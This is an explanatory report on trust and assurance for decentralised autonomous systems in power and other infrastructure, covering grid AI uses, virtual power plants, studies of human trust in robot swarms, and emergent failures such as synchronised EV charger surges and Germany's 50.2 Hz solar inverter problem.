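# Trust and assurance for decentralised autonomous systems in critical infrastructure

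## Decentralised autonomous systems in infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger the public or essential services, such as power, water, transport and communications. Operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes, keeps these systems running. Traditionally, sensors report to a control room, which sends instructions back. In a decentralised autonomous system, many machines or programs each sense their surroundings, decide and act, and no single controller monitors the whole system and commands every member. Engineers have proposed such systems for traffic lights, power grids and water networks. The difficulty is that the public relies on how the whole system behaves, while companies design, test and sell its members one at a time.

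### Agents, trust and assurance

An agent is a program or machine that senses, decides and acts without step-by-step human instruction. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes agents from the objects they monitor and whose state they change, such as water tanks, which have no computing ability. Sifakis calls an agent autonomous only if it performs at least one of these functions: interpreting ambiguous inputs, keeping a model of its environment up to date, choosing among goals, planning, or adapting its own behaviour. A thermostat is automated but not autonomous by this definition, because it switches a heater on at one temperature and off at another, its goals never change, and its readings need no interpretation.

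*Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (Ding and Pournaras, 2026) describes a road network in which the controller at each junction is an agent. Each agent measures its own queues, arrivals and waiting times, and perhaps the current phase of the neighbouring lights, then decides whether to extend a green light or switch it. The junctions form a multi-agent system, in which the agents' actions affect one another, because cars released by one junction arrive at the next. The network is decentralised because no single computer monitors every junction and controls every light. If traffic flows smoothly across town, that is emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole system that arises from interactions between agents and is not written into any single agent's program. Emergent behaviour can also be harmful. Ding and Pournaras point out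 that a junction that acts only to shorten its own queue may release too much traffic downstream and spread the congestion.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. A water engineer who leaves a pump controller running overnight trusts it. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system that justify relying on it, such as the controller's ability to keep the reservoir within its limits when a sensor fails. People may trust a system that is not trustworthy or distrust one that is. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. An engineer with calibrated trust leaves the controller alone in ordinary weather and takes over in a storm that exceeds its design limits.

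*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) divides trustworthiness into five dimensions: safety, robustness, transparency, accountability, and privacy with security. The paper adds that engineers of multi-agent systems have to evaluate the reliability of each agent's decisions and, separately, the integrity of what passes between agents, since a minor error in one agent's output can spread through the network.

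Assurance is planned work that gives justified confidence that a system meets its requirements. Outsiders often confuse its two parts, verification and validation. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification and the system serve the real need. At a pedestrian crossing, verification might confirm that the lights never show green to cars and pedestrians at the same time and always give pedestrians the specified eight seconds. Validation might still find that eight seconds is too short for an elderly person to cross.

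Assurance can also be lost after it is achieved. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report from a series of workshops with researchers, industry and government, concluded that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, meaning the environment, the assumptions in the reasoning, and the faults and threats that the engineers considered. For example, if an argument for a dam-gate controller assumes a certain range of river flows, new building upstream can invalidate it by changing the run-off, even if the controller itself is unchanged.

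### Why engineers propose decentralisation

The first reason to give up central control is scale. As the number of devices grows, a single controller has to gather more data, compute more decisions and send more commands, all of which takes communication, computing and time. Delay matters because many infrastructure decisions are urgent and local. For example, a traffic junction controller that already has the queue length does not need to wait for a distant server.

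Data privacy is another reason to decentralise. Ding and Pournaras observe that it hardly matters for traffic lights but matters a good deal in power grids, where microgrids (small local power networks) and substations hold operational data that may be sensitive or costly to pool. Agents can coordinate by exchanging only selected information with their neighbours, without giving all their data to one party.

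A system that depends on one controller has a single point of failure, where a fault or an intruder can bring everything down. With local control, the rest of the system can keep working after the loss of one junction or communication link, because neighbouring junctions still have their own measurements. Ding and Pournaras distinguish this robustness, the ability to carry on through a disturbance, from resilience, which also requires the system to recover and reorganise afterwards.

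These arguments show that decentralised control suits the way infrastructure is structured, but not that any particular system works. Ding and Pournaras themselves call the approach "promising but conditional". They write about multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which agents learn by trial and reward in a shared environment, and they see two obstacles. An agent with only local information can hardly tell whether a result came from its own action or a neighbour's. Agents also need to communicate, both to learn and to act, over links that have limited capacity and sometimes fail. Separately, if every device in a decentralised system runs the same software from the same supplier, that software is a single point of failure.

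### Fixed rules, learned controllers and language models

Decentralisation describes where decisions happen. How an agent reaches its decision is another matter, and the answer makes a large difference to assurance.

The oldest method is a fixed rule, such as closing a valve when a tank is full. Industrial controllers commonly run such rules in ladder logic, a programming style that resembles a wiring diagram of switches and relays, and an engineer can read the program line by line. A learned controller instead uses a model fitted to data, which can capture complicated relationships that nobody wrote down. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), warns owners that it may be hard to work out why a model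 made a decision. It also warns that a model may lose accuracy when conditions move away from its training data, for example after a change to the plant.

Large language models, the machine-learning models behind chatbots, produce text in response to a request. Their builders usually add some randomness, so the same input can produce different outputs. An agent built on a language model runs the model in a loop, which Al-Refai and colleagues describe in four steps. The agent observes the state of its environment, reasons about what to do, acts by issuing a command or using a software tool, and updates its memory before the next round. Such an agent can carry out sequences of actions that its designers did not list in advance. Errors can accumulate from round to round, and some physical actions cannot be undone.

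Ranking these methods from primitive to advanced would be a mistake, and so would assuming that infrastructure is moving steadily up the ranking. Sifakis argues that autonomy should be tied to what a system does and not to any technique, and a decentralised system can run entirely on fixed rules. However, a system made up of simple members can still be complex as a whole.

### Where AI sits in a utility

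Engineers often describe an industrial organisation's computers with the Purdue Model, which arranges them in levels, from the equipment that touches the physical process (level 0) to the business offices (levels 4 and 5). The nine agencies used the model to map established and potential uses of AI.

| Purdue level | What sits there | Uses of AI that CISA and its partners list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplying data for training models or for spotting deviations |
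| 1: local controllers | Programmable controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing load or holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Control systems and operator screens for one process | Predictive models that warn operators of early equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Operations management, databases of past readings | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
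| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Language models and agents for workflows; combined analysis of OT and office data, including threat detection |

In this scheme, predictive models are mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. Level 1 deserves the closest scrutiny because a model there can affect equipment without a person in between. The examples at that level are small models with narrow tasks. Models at higher levels typically produce warnings, forecasts or recommendations.

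### What advises, what acts and what is still on trial

The uses that grid operators described in 2026 mostly fit that pattern. PJM, which runs the high-voltage grid in much of the eastern United States, uses a tool called HyperQ to review applications for grid connections, including proof that a developer controls the proposed site. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), saw possible uses for AI in forecasting, outage planning and operator training, but said, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reported that in New York, Consolidated Edison uses AI for customer service and inspections, and the New York Power Authority uses it to analyse drone data on vegetation.

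The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which manages the grid for most of the state, uses a group of AI agents daily to review planned outages of power stations and lines, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Each night the software analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, before human reviewers start work. Other agents answer questions about procedures and watch critical outages for new problems. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the product, so the performance figures come from the vendor. The account still shows agents moving closer to grid operations than the agencies' table would suggest. CAISO's system is multi-agent but not decentralised, because a central program, called an orchestrator, coordinates the agents. It is also advisory, as human reviewers make the final decisions.

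Other work is still at the research or funding stage. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported in December that the Texas grid operator ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are developing machine learning for connection planning. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). According to Ding and Pournaras, decentralised MARL has not yet met the conditions for practical deployment.

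Autonomous systems are harder to count, because fixed-rule controllers act on their own everywhere and some AI arrives inside purchased equipment. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey et al., 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study of electricity transmission and distribution, found that utilities adopt digital technology by building it, buying products that contain it, or installing edge devices that carry it, such as smart meters. Small utilities mostly buy products and often lack the bargaining power to have them changed.

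Regulators may not have a full picture either. Utility Dive reported that on 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file an inventory of every AI use within 60 days. The commission cited risks including hallucinations and "functional brittleness". In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert said most utilities would be unable to reconstruct an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons after the event. Announcing new guidance on AI agents in May, CISA (2026) described them as increasingly integrated into "mission-critical environments" and listed emergent behaviours among the risks. "Mission-critical environments" covers far more than physical control, so the description is weak evidence that such agents are operating valves or breakers.

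### A fleet of chargers and home batteries

Home batteries and car chargers are the clearest large-scale case of many small devices acting on the physical grid. In a hypothetical region, 100,000 homes each have a battery and a car charger. Every device receives an electricity price that changes through the day, and charges when power is cheap. It also measures the grid's frequency, the rate at which alternating current cycles, nominally 50 or 60 times a second depending on the country. Frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand, so a device can detect a shortage at its own socket without receiving a message.

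A simple rule turns that measurement into help. Let each battery discharge with power

P = K × (f₀ − f)

where f₀ is the nominal frequency, f the measured one, and K a number that sets how strongly the battery responds. Suppose f₀ is 50 hertz, K is 25 kilowatts per hertz, and each battery can supply at most 5 kilowatts. If frequency drops to 49.95 hertz, each battery supplies 1.25 kilowatts and the fleet supplies 125 megawatts. At 49.8 hertz every battery reaches its limit and the fleet gives 500 megawatts. Chargers can help in the same way by slowing down. Conventional power stations have long adjusted their output on the same principle.

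A battery that follows only this rule is automated by Sifakis's test. If each device also predicts when its household will need the car, plans the night's charging, and exchanges messages with neighbouring devices to avoid overloading their shared cable, the devices become autonomous agents. Because no central computer commands them, the fleet is a decentralised multi-agent system.

Real fleets have already reached this size. On 29 July 2025, more than 100,000 Californian households sent power from home batteries to the grid between 7 and 9 p.m. Inside Climate News' *Virtual Power Plants Showed Up for Their Biggest Test Yet* put the total at 535 megawatts, roughly half of San Francisco's peak demand on a normal day. That is at most a little over 5 kilowatts per home. According to Latitude Media's *Running the numbers on Tesla and Sunrun's massive California VPP test*, the consultancy Brattle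 Group found that output stayed flat for the full two hours, like a conventional plant's, and that the average reduction equalled about 1.9% of CAISO's peak net demand. One participant could follow the event on a phone app but noticed no change at home.

Engineers call such a fleet a virtual power plant. Tesla's *What Is a Virtual Power Plant?* (2025) defines it as a network of customers' batteries, thermostats, chargers and solar systems that respond to signals from a grid or programme operator. Because they depend on these signals, today's virtual power plants are less decentralised than the imagined fleet, whose members coordinate among themselves. The Californian result shows that many small batteries can deliver a planned block of power on a summer evening, but not how they would behave without an operator's signal or during a sudden fault.

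Several parties are involved in the fleet. Households own the devices, and manufacturers supply the devices and their software. An aggregator, a company that bundles many homes into one service, enrols the households and runs the programme. Energy-Storage.news' *Tesla, Sunrun hail 'win-win for the household and the grid'* reports that the grid operator pays the aggregator, which then pays customers for the use of their batteries, in Sunrun's case $150 per battery per season. One firm can fill two of these roles, as Tesla does by making batteries and aggregating them. A local network company maintains the cables and transformers in the street, while the grid operator balances supply and demand across the region. In the imagined fleet, the aggregator sets goals and limits but does not command each device. Everyone connected to the grid depends on the result, including people who have no battery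 and have signed no contract.

Householders can decline to join virtual power plants. In *Low virtual power plant uptake?*, Jones (2026) reports that participation in Australia is around 5 to 10%, depending on the source. The national market operator's 2024 plan had predicted that about 42% of consumers' energy devices would be coordinated. Jones, an energy specialist at the Australian National University who often talks to householders about these schemes, was not certain why so few had joined.

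## How non-expert users come to trust a collective system

Householders who decline to join a virtual power plant may be avoiding a poor system or passing up a good one. Enrolment figures alone do not show which, so researchers have to compare how much people trust the system with how much trust it deserves.

### Relying too much and too little

The usual starting point is Lee and See's 2004 account of trust in automation. As Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues summarise it in *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions, and Reliance Behaviors*, people judge what the automation does and how well, how it does it, and why. When their trust is poorly calibrated, they may trust too much and leave a failing system running, or trust too little and switch off a good one. *On the Establishment of Trust* (Lipps and Sinthungu, 2026) treats both errors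 as the same problem, because in each case users lack good cues about when the system is competent.

A household in the charger fleet can make either mistake. Suppose the charger's plan leaves the car short of charge once in 90 ordinary nights and four times in the 10 coldest nights. Each failure costs the household a £20 taxi. Overriding the plan and charging immediately always fills the car, but adds £1 to the electricity bill each time.

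- A household that never overrides pays for five taxis, or £100.
- A household that overrides every night also pays £100, all of it for dearer electricity.
- A household that overrides only on cold nights pays £10 for electricity and £20 for one taxi, or £30.

The charger succeeds on 95% of nights, but that average would not help much unless the household also knew that the success rate is different on cold nights.

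### What changes when there are many agents

A household with a single charger might learn this from a winter's experience. It learns much less about a fleet, because it sees only its own devices. If one battery in every thousand fails on a given evening, 100 of the 100,000 households experience a failure, yet the fleet loses only half a megawatt of its 500. Conversely, every battery may work as advertised at home while their combined behaviour strains the grid.

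Nobody could follow every device, even with access to the data. *The road forward with swarm systems* points out that air traffic controllers, with extensive training and strict rules, manage only about a dozen aircraft at a time. People therefore tend to watch a large group as a whole. Brown, Goodrich and colleagues, in *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, propose that the basic thing a person perceives in a swarm is its collective state. Watching the whole can mislead people, however. In *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Nam, Walker and colleagues (2017) found that operators running a search mission tended to base their decisions on the swarm's physical characteristics rather than its performance.

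A visible failure may also make people distrust everything connected to the failed component. Psychologists use the term system-wide trust for the tendency to extend trust or distrust from one component to the whole system. Whether this is a mistake depends on the cause of the failure. If a damaged cable stops one battery, its neighbours are as reliable as before, but if the cause is a software update that every battery received, there is good reason to worry about all of them. A householder cannot easily tell which has happened.

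Lost trust may be slow to return. Earlier research had described trust as quick to lose and slow to gain, so Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, built a model in which a supervisor's trust can respond differently to good and bad performance. They fitted it to data from 51 volunteers who supervised a simulated ring of search robots.

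A household may not know whom to ask when its car hasn't charged. The cause might be the manufacturer's software, the aggregator's limits, a neighbour's charger or the capacity of the street cable. Lipps and Sinthungu argue that trust becomes fragile when nobody knows who is accountable, even if the system is behaving as designed.

### Experiments with robot swarms

The closest laboratory evidence comes from studies of robot swarms, groups of robots that follow local rules and coordinate with their neighbours. The participants' roles matter when applying the results to householders. Some participants used a service, some only watched, and others acted as operators with some control.

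*Towards Understanding the Impact of Swarm Motion on Human Trust* (Abu-Aisheh, Suneesh and colleagues, 2025) studied novices' trust in a robot swarm in an automated cloakroom. In 20 trials, the robots moved either in a structured, grid-like way or in an organic, adaptive way. Questionnaires and eye-tracking indicated that performance and reliability were the main drivers of trust, while the style of motion affected how predictable the swarm seemed. This is encouraging for calibration, since trust ought to depend on reliability. However, the experiment was small, and it controlled performance across the two styles, so it did not compare a reliable swarm with an unreliable one.

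In a 2020 experiment that Hamdan and colleagues describe, Capiola and colleagues made some of the robots in swarms fail. Participants watched recordings of the swarms searching for targets and rated how willing they would be to rely on each swarm in future. They were less willing to rely on swarms with a larger share of failed robots, even though the swarms with the most failures had found the most targets.

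Hamdan and colleagues then gave people some control and a financial stake. They recruited 26 members of the public in a Midwestern US city to operate a simulated swarm of 256 robots, and analysed the 23 complete sets of results. Each person ran six three-minute searches and earned ten cents for every target found. One minute into each search, between 5% and 50% of the robots failed, after which the participant could change the swarm's direction once. When 5% failed, the average trustworthiness rating was 3.67 out of 5 and participants waited an average of 33 seconds before intervening. When half failed, the averages were 3.09 and 14 seconds.

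None of these effects was statistically significant. The pandemic had cut recruitment short, leaving a sample too small to detect effects of that size reliably, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the 2020 result. People who rated the swarm as more trustworthy also said they were more willing to rely on it (a correlation of 0.35), but neither answer was clearly related to how long they waited before intervening (correlations of −0.01 and −0.10). Trust questionnaires may therefore be a poor guide to when people will press an override button.

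A later online experiment controlled for the number of targets found. Participants were again less willing to rely on the swarm as more robots failed, and they also thought it was less cohesive and worse at finding targets. As system-wide trust predicts, they trusted the whole swarm less even after controlling for its results.

Appearances also mattered when no robot failed. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (Miyauchi, Groß and Chen, 2026), 90 online observers watched simulated teams of ten robots that had to find a target area and gather in it. The 125 teams differed in the robots' speed, their distance from one another and how long each robot broadcast the target's location before going there. Each observer rated 15 teams for warmth (how friendly, approachable or cooperative they seemed), for competence, and as potential teammates.

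Longer broadcasting made a team seem warmer, and wider spacing made it seem more competent. Speed affected how quickly teams finished but did not change either rating. Miyauchi and colleagues put the measures on a common scale to predict which teams people preferred. Perceived competence had a coefficient of 0.92, perceived warmth 0.74 and actual performance only 0.12.

The 0.12 covers only what actual speed of completion adds once perceived competence is in the model. Perceived competence is itself partly a judgement of performance, so the figure does not show that performance hardly matters to people. The observers were also choosing teammates, not deciding whether a system is safe. Still, the result should worry anyone who expects users to assess a swarm by watching it, because a designer could make a fleet more appealing by having its devices look helpful, without making it more reliable.

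Miyauchi and colleagues also brought 16 people into a laboratory, where each steered one robot in a team with nine autonomous ones. Over 20 rounds, participants earned 50 pence each time the team succeeded. They still tended to rate highly the teams that the observers had rated highly, but they rated the best-liked teams lower than the observers had and the least-liked teams higher.

In a larger experiment, the information people received changed their trust, although the robots stayed the same. Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, recruited 120 people online to operate simulated drones searching a park for casualties. Only seven had ever operated a drone, so nearly all were lay people. The drones sent back blurry pictures, and the participants decided whether each showed a casualty. One group could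 also request a sharper picture, which took time to arrive.

| | Blurry pictures only | Sharper pictures on request |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating | 2.18 | 2.53 |
| Average workload rating | 4.14 | 4.84 |
| Pictures classified | 720 | 656 |
| Correct classifications | 73% | 87% |
| Casualties wrongly dismissed | 83 | 49 |

Abioye and colleagues concluded that the two groups performed about equally well overall, because the better-informed group was more accurate but slower. That conclusion depends on their scoring, which gave speed twice the weight of accuracy. A rescue service that cared most about missed casualties would prefer the better-informed group. The extra trust was partly deserved, since people and drones together made fewer mistakes. But the drones were no better at searching, and a questionnaire about trust in "the swarm" does not separate trust in the robots from trust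 in the screen through which people see them.

### What an explanation should contain

If appearances are a poor guide, the system could explain its behaviour instead. Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023), in *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, asked 26 swarm specialists what such explanations should cover. The specialists considered scenarios in which a drone swarm searching for hurricane survivors suddenly stopped on its way or missed some of the casualties. They suggested reasons for each failure and wrote down the questions they would ask to investigate it. Their answers fell into six categories.

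| Category | Times in explanations | Times in questions | Similar question about the charger fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 24 | 18 | How many chargers on the street agreed to slow down? |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 | What is tonight's charging plan, and why this one? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | Did the charger lose contact with its neighbours? |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | Is the frequency sensor working? |
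| Scheduling | 14 | 8 | Why did this car wait while the one next door charged? |
| Architecture and design | 5 | 6 | What conditions did the designers prepare the fleet for? |

Consensus came first because often no single robot makes a swarm's decision. The specialists wanted to know how many robots supported a decision, on what evidence, and whether that support was still changing. Many of their questions about scheduling were comparative, such as why one group of robots had received a task instead of another, or what would happen if the two groups swapped.

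They also expected explanation to be difficult. An operator in an emergency may have no time to read one. The amount of irrelevant detail grows rapidly with the number of agents, so someone has to decide what a summary leaves out. An explanation may also be out of date by the time it arrives, because a swarm with poor communications has incomplete information about its own state. One specialist thought it might be better to show nothing than an explanation that no longer matched the swarm's state.

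Summaries of the whole group seem to suit users. *Designing a user-centered interaction interface for human–swarm teaming* (Soorati, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports a study with 100 participants in which showing a swarm as a heat map improved usability and acceptance. Abioye and colleagues report that people preferred heat maps for large swarms and urgent tasks, and views of individual drones for finding faults. By analogy, a householder's app might show the state of the street by default and the household's own charger when something goes wrong.

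Naiseh and colleagues surveyed no lay users, and their list of topics suits people who debug swarms. A householder may care less about consensus between chargers than about whether the car will be ready by seven and who pays if it is not.

### Whether explanation calibrates trust

An explanation that raises everyone's trust helps people who trusted the system too little but harms those who already trusted it too much. To show that an explanation calibrates trust, researchers have to check whether people rely on the system more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

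Much of the evidence shows only that explanations increase trust. Naiseh and colleagues describe an experiment by Mualla and colleagues in which participants received no explanation, a detailed explanation from every agent, or a filtered selection. People preferred the filtered version, which led to more trust and a better understanding of the swarm's behaviour. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* likewise found that people trusted and accepted robots more when their behaviour was explainable and easy to read. However, Lipps and Sinthungu warn that explanations can increase confidence without improving decisions, making a system seem more trustworthy than it is.

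Two experiments come closer to showing calibration. In a vehicle-management task, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* found that people trusted a more transparent system more and used it more accurately. Displaying the automation's confidence did not have that effect. In the other experiment, 32 people worked with swarms that differed in reliability and transparency. People were better at rejecting the swarm's errors when their trust rested on its transparency, and worse when it rested on its reliability. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a good record makes people complacent and that seeing how the system works keeps them alert.

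Explanation can calibrate trust, at least for people who work with a system and decide when to accept its output. A householder who plugs in a car and leaves it to charge overnight is in a very different position, so the same may not hold for them.

### Households that hand over their charging

Field trials show what people do when automation controls something they own. The trial most like the imagined fleet took place on Bruny Island in Tasmania, where a single ageing cable supplies most of the island. The CONSORT project coordinated solar panels and batteries in people's homes to reduce the load on the cable. *Consumer Energy Systems Providing Cost Effective Grid Support*, published by the Australian Renewable Energy Agency (ARENA), describes the control platform as fully automated and distributed. ARENA's *CONSORT Lessons Learnt During Trial Deployment* reports that the batteries cut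 diesel generation by 33%, with about half of the reduction due to the coordination software, and that the community remained engaged throughout.

ARENA's *CONSORT Social Science Report* describes how social scientists spent three years on the project and studied 34 participating households in depth, covering their emotional responses to the equipment as well as the installation and payments. BIEN's *CONSORT Battery Trial Report* (2019) adds that some people did not want to be part of a wider energy scheme and that price signals did not always change behaviour, so payment is evidently not enough for everyone.

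Trials of car charging have been much larger. Metcalfe, Schein and colleagues, in *AI in Charge*, evaluated a British electricity tariff under which software charges customers' cars when wholesale power is cheap. The randomised trial covered more than 13,000 households over 12 months, according to EV Fleet World's *AI-managed EV charging could dramatically cut energy bills*. The researchers randomised the incentives to enrol, which let them separate the tariff's effect from the habits of people who choose such tariffs. The tariff reduced household electricity use at peak times by 42%.

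Drivers seem to have left the EV charging software alone. Evison (2025), in *AI-managed EV charging 'could save £650' on bills*, reported that they "highly accepted" the automation, citing a figure of 97.7% of total electricity consumption. However, a share of energy doesn't show how many drivers accepted it. A driver who overrides the charger once, on the night before an urgent journey, barely changes the total, but that night may decide whether the driver stays with the scheme.

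Surveys of participants are favourable too. In the CrowdFlex trial, led by Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), drivers were paid to keep their cars plugged in and available. NESO sent its summer 2025 survey to more than 19,000 participants and analysed 6,923 responses (36%). Of these respondents, 80% reported a broadly positive experience. If no one else had a positive experience, that would be about 29% of everyone surveyed. The true figure is probably higher, but the survey did not include people who had declined to join the trial.

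Burlig, Bushnell and Rapson (2026), in *If you build it, they may not come*, avoided this problem by including every electric car in a Californian utility's territory. Enrolment in managed charging was low even when the incentives were high. The researchers could rule out even a modest average effect of the programme on electricity use across all the households, including those that never joined. Earlier trials had found large effects among households that had volunteered for an experiment.

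The British and Californian results are compatible, because automated charging can work very well for people who accept it even when most people who receive an offer ignore it. Participation in Australian virtual power plants is also low, at around 5 to 10%. But low enrolment is weak evidence of distrust, because people also don't join schemes they haven't noticed or can't be bothered with. High acceptance is equally weak evidence of calibrated trust, because a driver who saves up to £650 and always finds the car charged has good reason to stay on the tariff without having formed any view about the fleet's effect on the grid.

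### Judging for oneself or relying on institutions

Lay users can arguably judge such systems themselves. The cloakroom's novices responded to reliability more than to style. The organisations interviewed for *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics* also set sensible limits based on what they knew of their own work. Six of the seven said they would trust a swarm, four of them with conditions. A charity shop would let robots sort and handle its goods, but not set prices without supervision. A supermarket reasoned that its products already suffered damage, so a swarm that made some mistakes could still be an improvement. The one refusal came from a large retailer, which wanted to know at any time where everything in its warehouse was and why.

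These judgements are about a service that the user can observe, but the safety of a fleet is mostly invisible. Suppose a flaw in the fleet causes a regional blackout once every ten years on average. A household would have roughly a 90% chance of getting through its first year without one. If it did, even careful observation during that year would not have shown it any difference from a sound fleet. People who depend on the same grid but own no battery have even less evidence to judge by.

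A museum in the same interviews worried that a robot might collide with an object in its collection, and said it would trust the swarm if the system were proven safe. That proof has to come from someone with access to the design and the test results. Lipps and Sinthungu argue that people in modern societies already trust the governance of large systems as well as individuals, and that critical infrastructure needs oversight, recourse and continuous assurance. *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining ethical risk assessment, standards, and verification and validation over a swarm's whole life cycle. Even Users TCP's *Social License to Automate*, a two-year project by 16 researchers in six countries, is introduced with a question that is mainly about a company, namely whether people would trust an aggregator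 to control their battery or car.

Institutions can also be wrong, and a householder who cannot assess a fleet may be no better at assessing its regulator. New York's utility regulator, for example, had to order companies to list their uses of AI. Lipps and Sinthungu consider one-time certification inadequate for systems that change through updates and retraining. They also warn that human oversight can be symbolic when the people in charge have little power to intervene.

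Users can also trust institutions too much or too little, but that does not make their own judgement any better at detecting a rare fault. They can use evidence about an institution without understanding control theory. A householder can find out whether the body that approved a fleet is independent of the company selling it, whether approval lapses after a major software change, and whether that body has ever withdrawn an approval.

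Redress gives users a more direct reason to trust a system. The Battery Storage and Grid Integration Program at the Australian National University studied households' experiences with new energy technology in partnership with the Energy and Water Ombudsman Victoria, which handles customers' complaints. An ombudsman can obtain compensation for a household without the household first having to work out which company was at fault. Collecting complaints from many homes can also reveal a pattern that no single household could see. In NESO's *CrowdFlex innovation project announces final domestic flexibility trial results*, Charlotte Johnson of CSE, which analysed households' experiences for the project, said that flexible energy use can be inclusive with "the correct support and protections".

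Redress works best for losses that a customer notices, such as an uncharged car or an incorrect payment. It comes too late to prevent a blackout, and liability for one may be hard to settle when a fleet has many owners. The household is therefore the right judge of whether the car is ready on time, the savings are worthwhile and the override works. It has to rely on an independent body to judge the fleet's effect on the grid, and that body needs a safety case (an argument backed by evidence) from the engineers. Certificates for individual chargers would not be enough, because the risk to the grid depends on what all 100,000 do together.

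## Why individually safe agents can form an unsafe system

A test of one charger shows how it behaves on a grid that it barely affects. When hundreds of thousands of chargers react to the same event, they change conditions on the grid enough that other equipment reacts too. This can cause harm even if no device is broken and none uses artificial intelligence.

### Chargers that start together

Suppose the fleet has grown to 250,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each, and the price of electricity drops at 10 p.m. Every charger has a car waiting and the same instruction, to start when power is cheap. Together they add

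250,000 × 7 kW = 1,750 MW

almost at once. The 100,000 home batteries in the earlier example could supply at most 500 megawatts, less than a third of the surge. Frequency would fall until power stations made up the rest, and if they were too slow, protective equipment would start cutting off customers. No charger would have malfunctioned. In fact, the more faithfully each one follows the price, the sharper the surge.

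A simple remedy is to make each charger wait a random time before starting. If the delays are spread evenly over 600 seconds, about 417 chargers start each second and demand climbs by about 2.9 megawatts per second. Random variation has little effect at this scale, since the number starting in any one second typically varies by only about 20. After ten minutes the fleet still draws 1,750 megawatts, but the grid operator has had ten minutes to raise generation. Because the delay slows the rise in demand without reducing its final level, it would not protect a street cable too small to supply every car at once.

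The UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* made this remedy law in Britain. By default, a charge point must wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes the charging rate. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be remotely adjustable. With a maximum of 1,800 seconds, the fleet's demand would rise by just under 1 megawatt per second. According to the UK Government's *Regulations*, a guide for sellers, the rules cover charge points sold for private use at homes and workplaces. The UK Government defines weekday peak hours as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m., which makes 10 p.m. an obvious time for many chargers to start.

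The rule has exceptions. An owner can cancel the delay, which matters little if few people do it. The delay also does not operate while a charge point provides "response DSR services", a form of demand-side response in which customers change their consumption to help the grid, presumably because help that arrives ten minutes late is useless in a sudden shortage. As a result, the chargers that react fastest to the grid have no random delay to keep them apart. The delays must also be independent of each other, because if a faulty update gave every charger the same "random" number, the whole surge would still arrive, a few minutes later.

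### Solar inverters with one shared threshold

Devices can synchronise without a shared price signal or message, because they all measure the same grid. Germany discovered this with its solar inverters, which convert the output of solar panels to alternating current. Michael Döring of the consultancy Ecofys explained that rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required generators on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately if frequency rose to 50.2 hertz. High frequency means generation exceeds demand, so switching off a small generator helps. Solar power was negligible at the time, so it did not matter that every inverter used the same threshold.

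*Grid-related ancillary services*, published by the German economics ministry (BMWi), describes an Ecofys study of what would happen if grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz while the sun was shining. By 2011, solar plants with a capacity of about 9 gigawatts, as much as 9 to 13 large power stations, would have shut down abruptly. The reserve shared across the European grid could cover only 3 gigawatts. A disturbance that began with too much power could therefore have ended with far too little, and possibly a blackout.

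If the frequency had fallen as far as 49.5 hertz, wind farms, biomass plants, small hydroelectric plants and combined heat and power plants with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts would also have disconnected, according to a further study for the ministry. Their loss would have worsened the existing power shortage.

The *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) by FNN, the German body that writes technical rules for networks, proposed two fixes. Some inverters would reduce their output gradually as frequency rose. Others would still switch off abruptly, but not all at the same frequency. If the shut-off points were spread evenly from 50.2 to 51.2 hertz, a rise to 50.3 hertz would disconnect a tenth of the 9 gigawatts, well within the reserve. This is the same idea as the chargers' random delay, applied to frequency instead of time.

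FNN counted about 315,000 systems that needed this one number changed and estimated the cost at €65 million to €175 million. Most needed a visit, because remote maintenance was often possible only for much larger systems. The government made the work compulsory in July 2012 through the *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (2012), its ordinance on grid stability. Installers were due to finish some 90,000 medium-sized systems by May 2014, but pv magazine (2014) reported delays, which Germany's Renewable Energies Agency blamed on the number of parties involved: network operators, owners, installers and inverter manufacturers.

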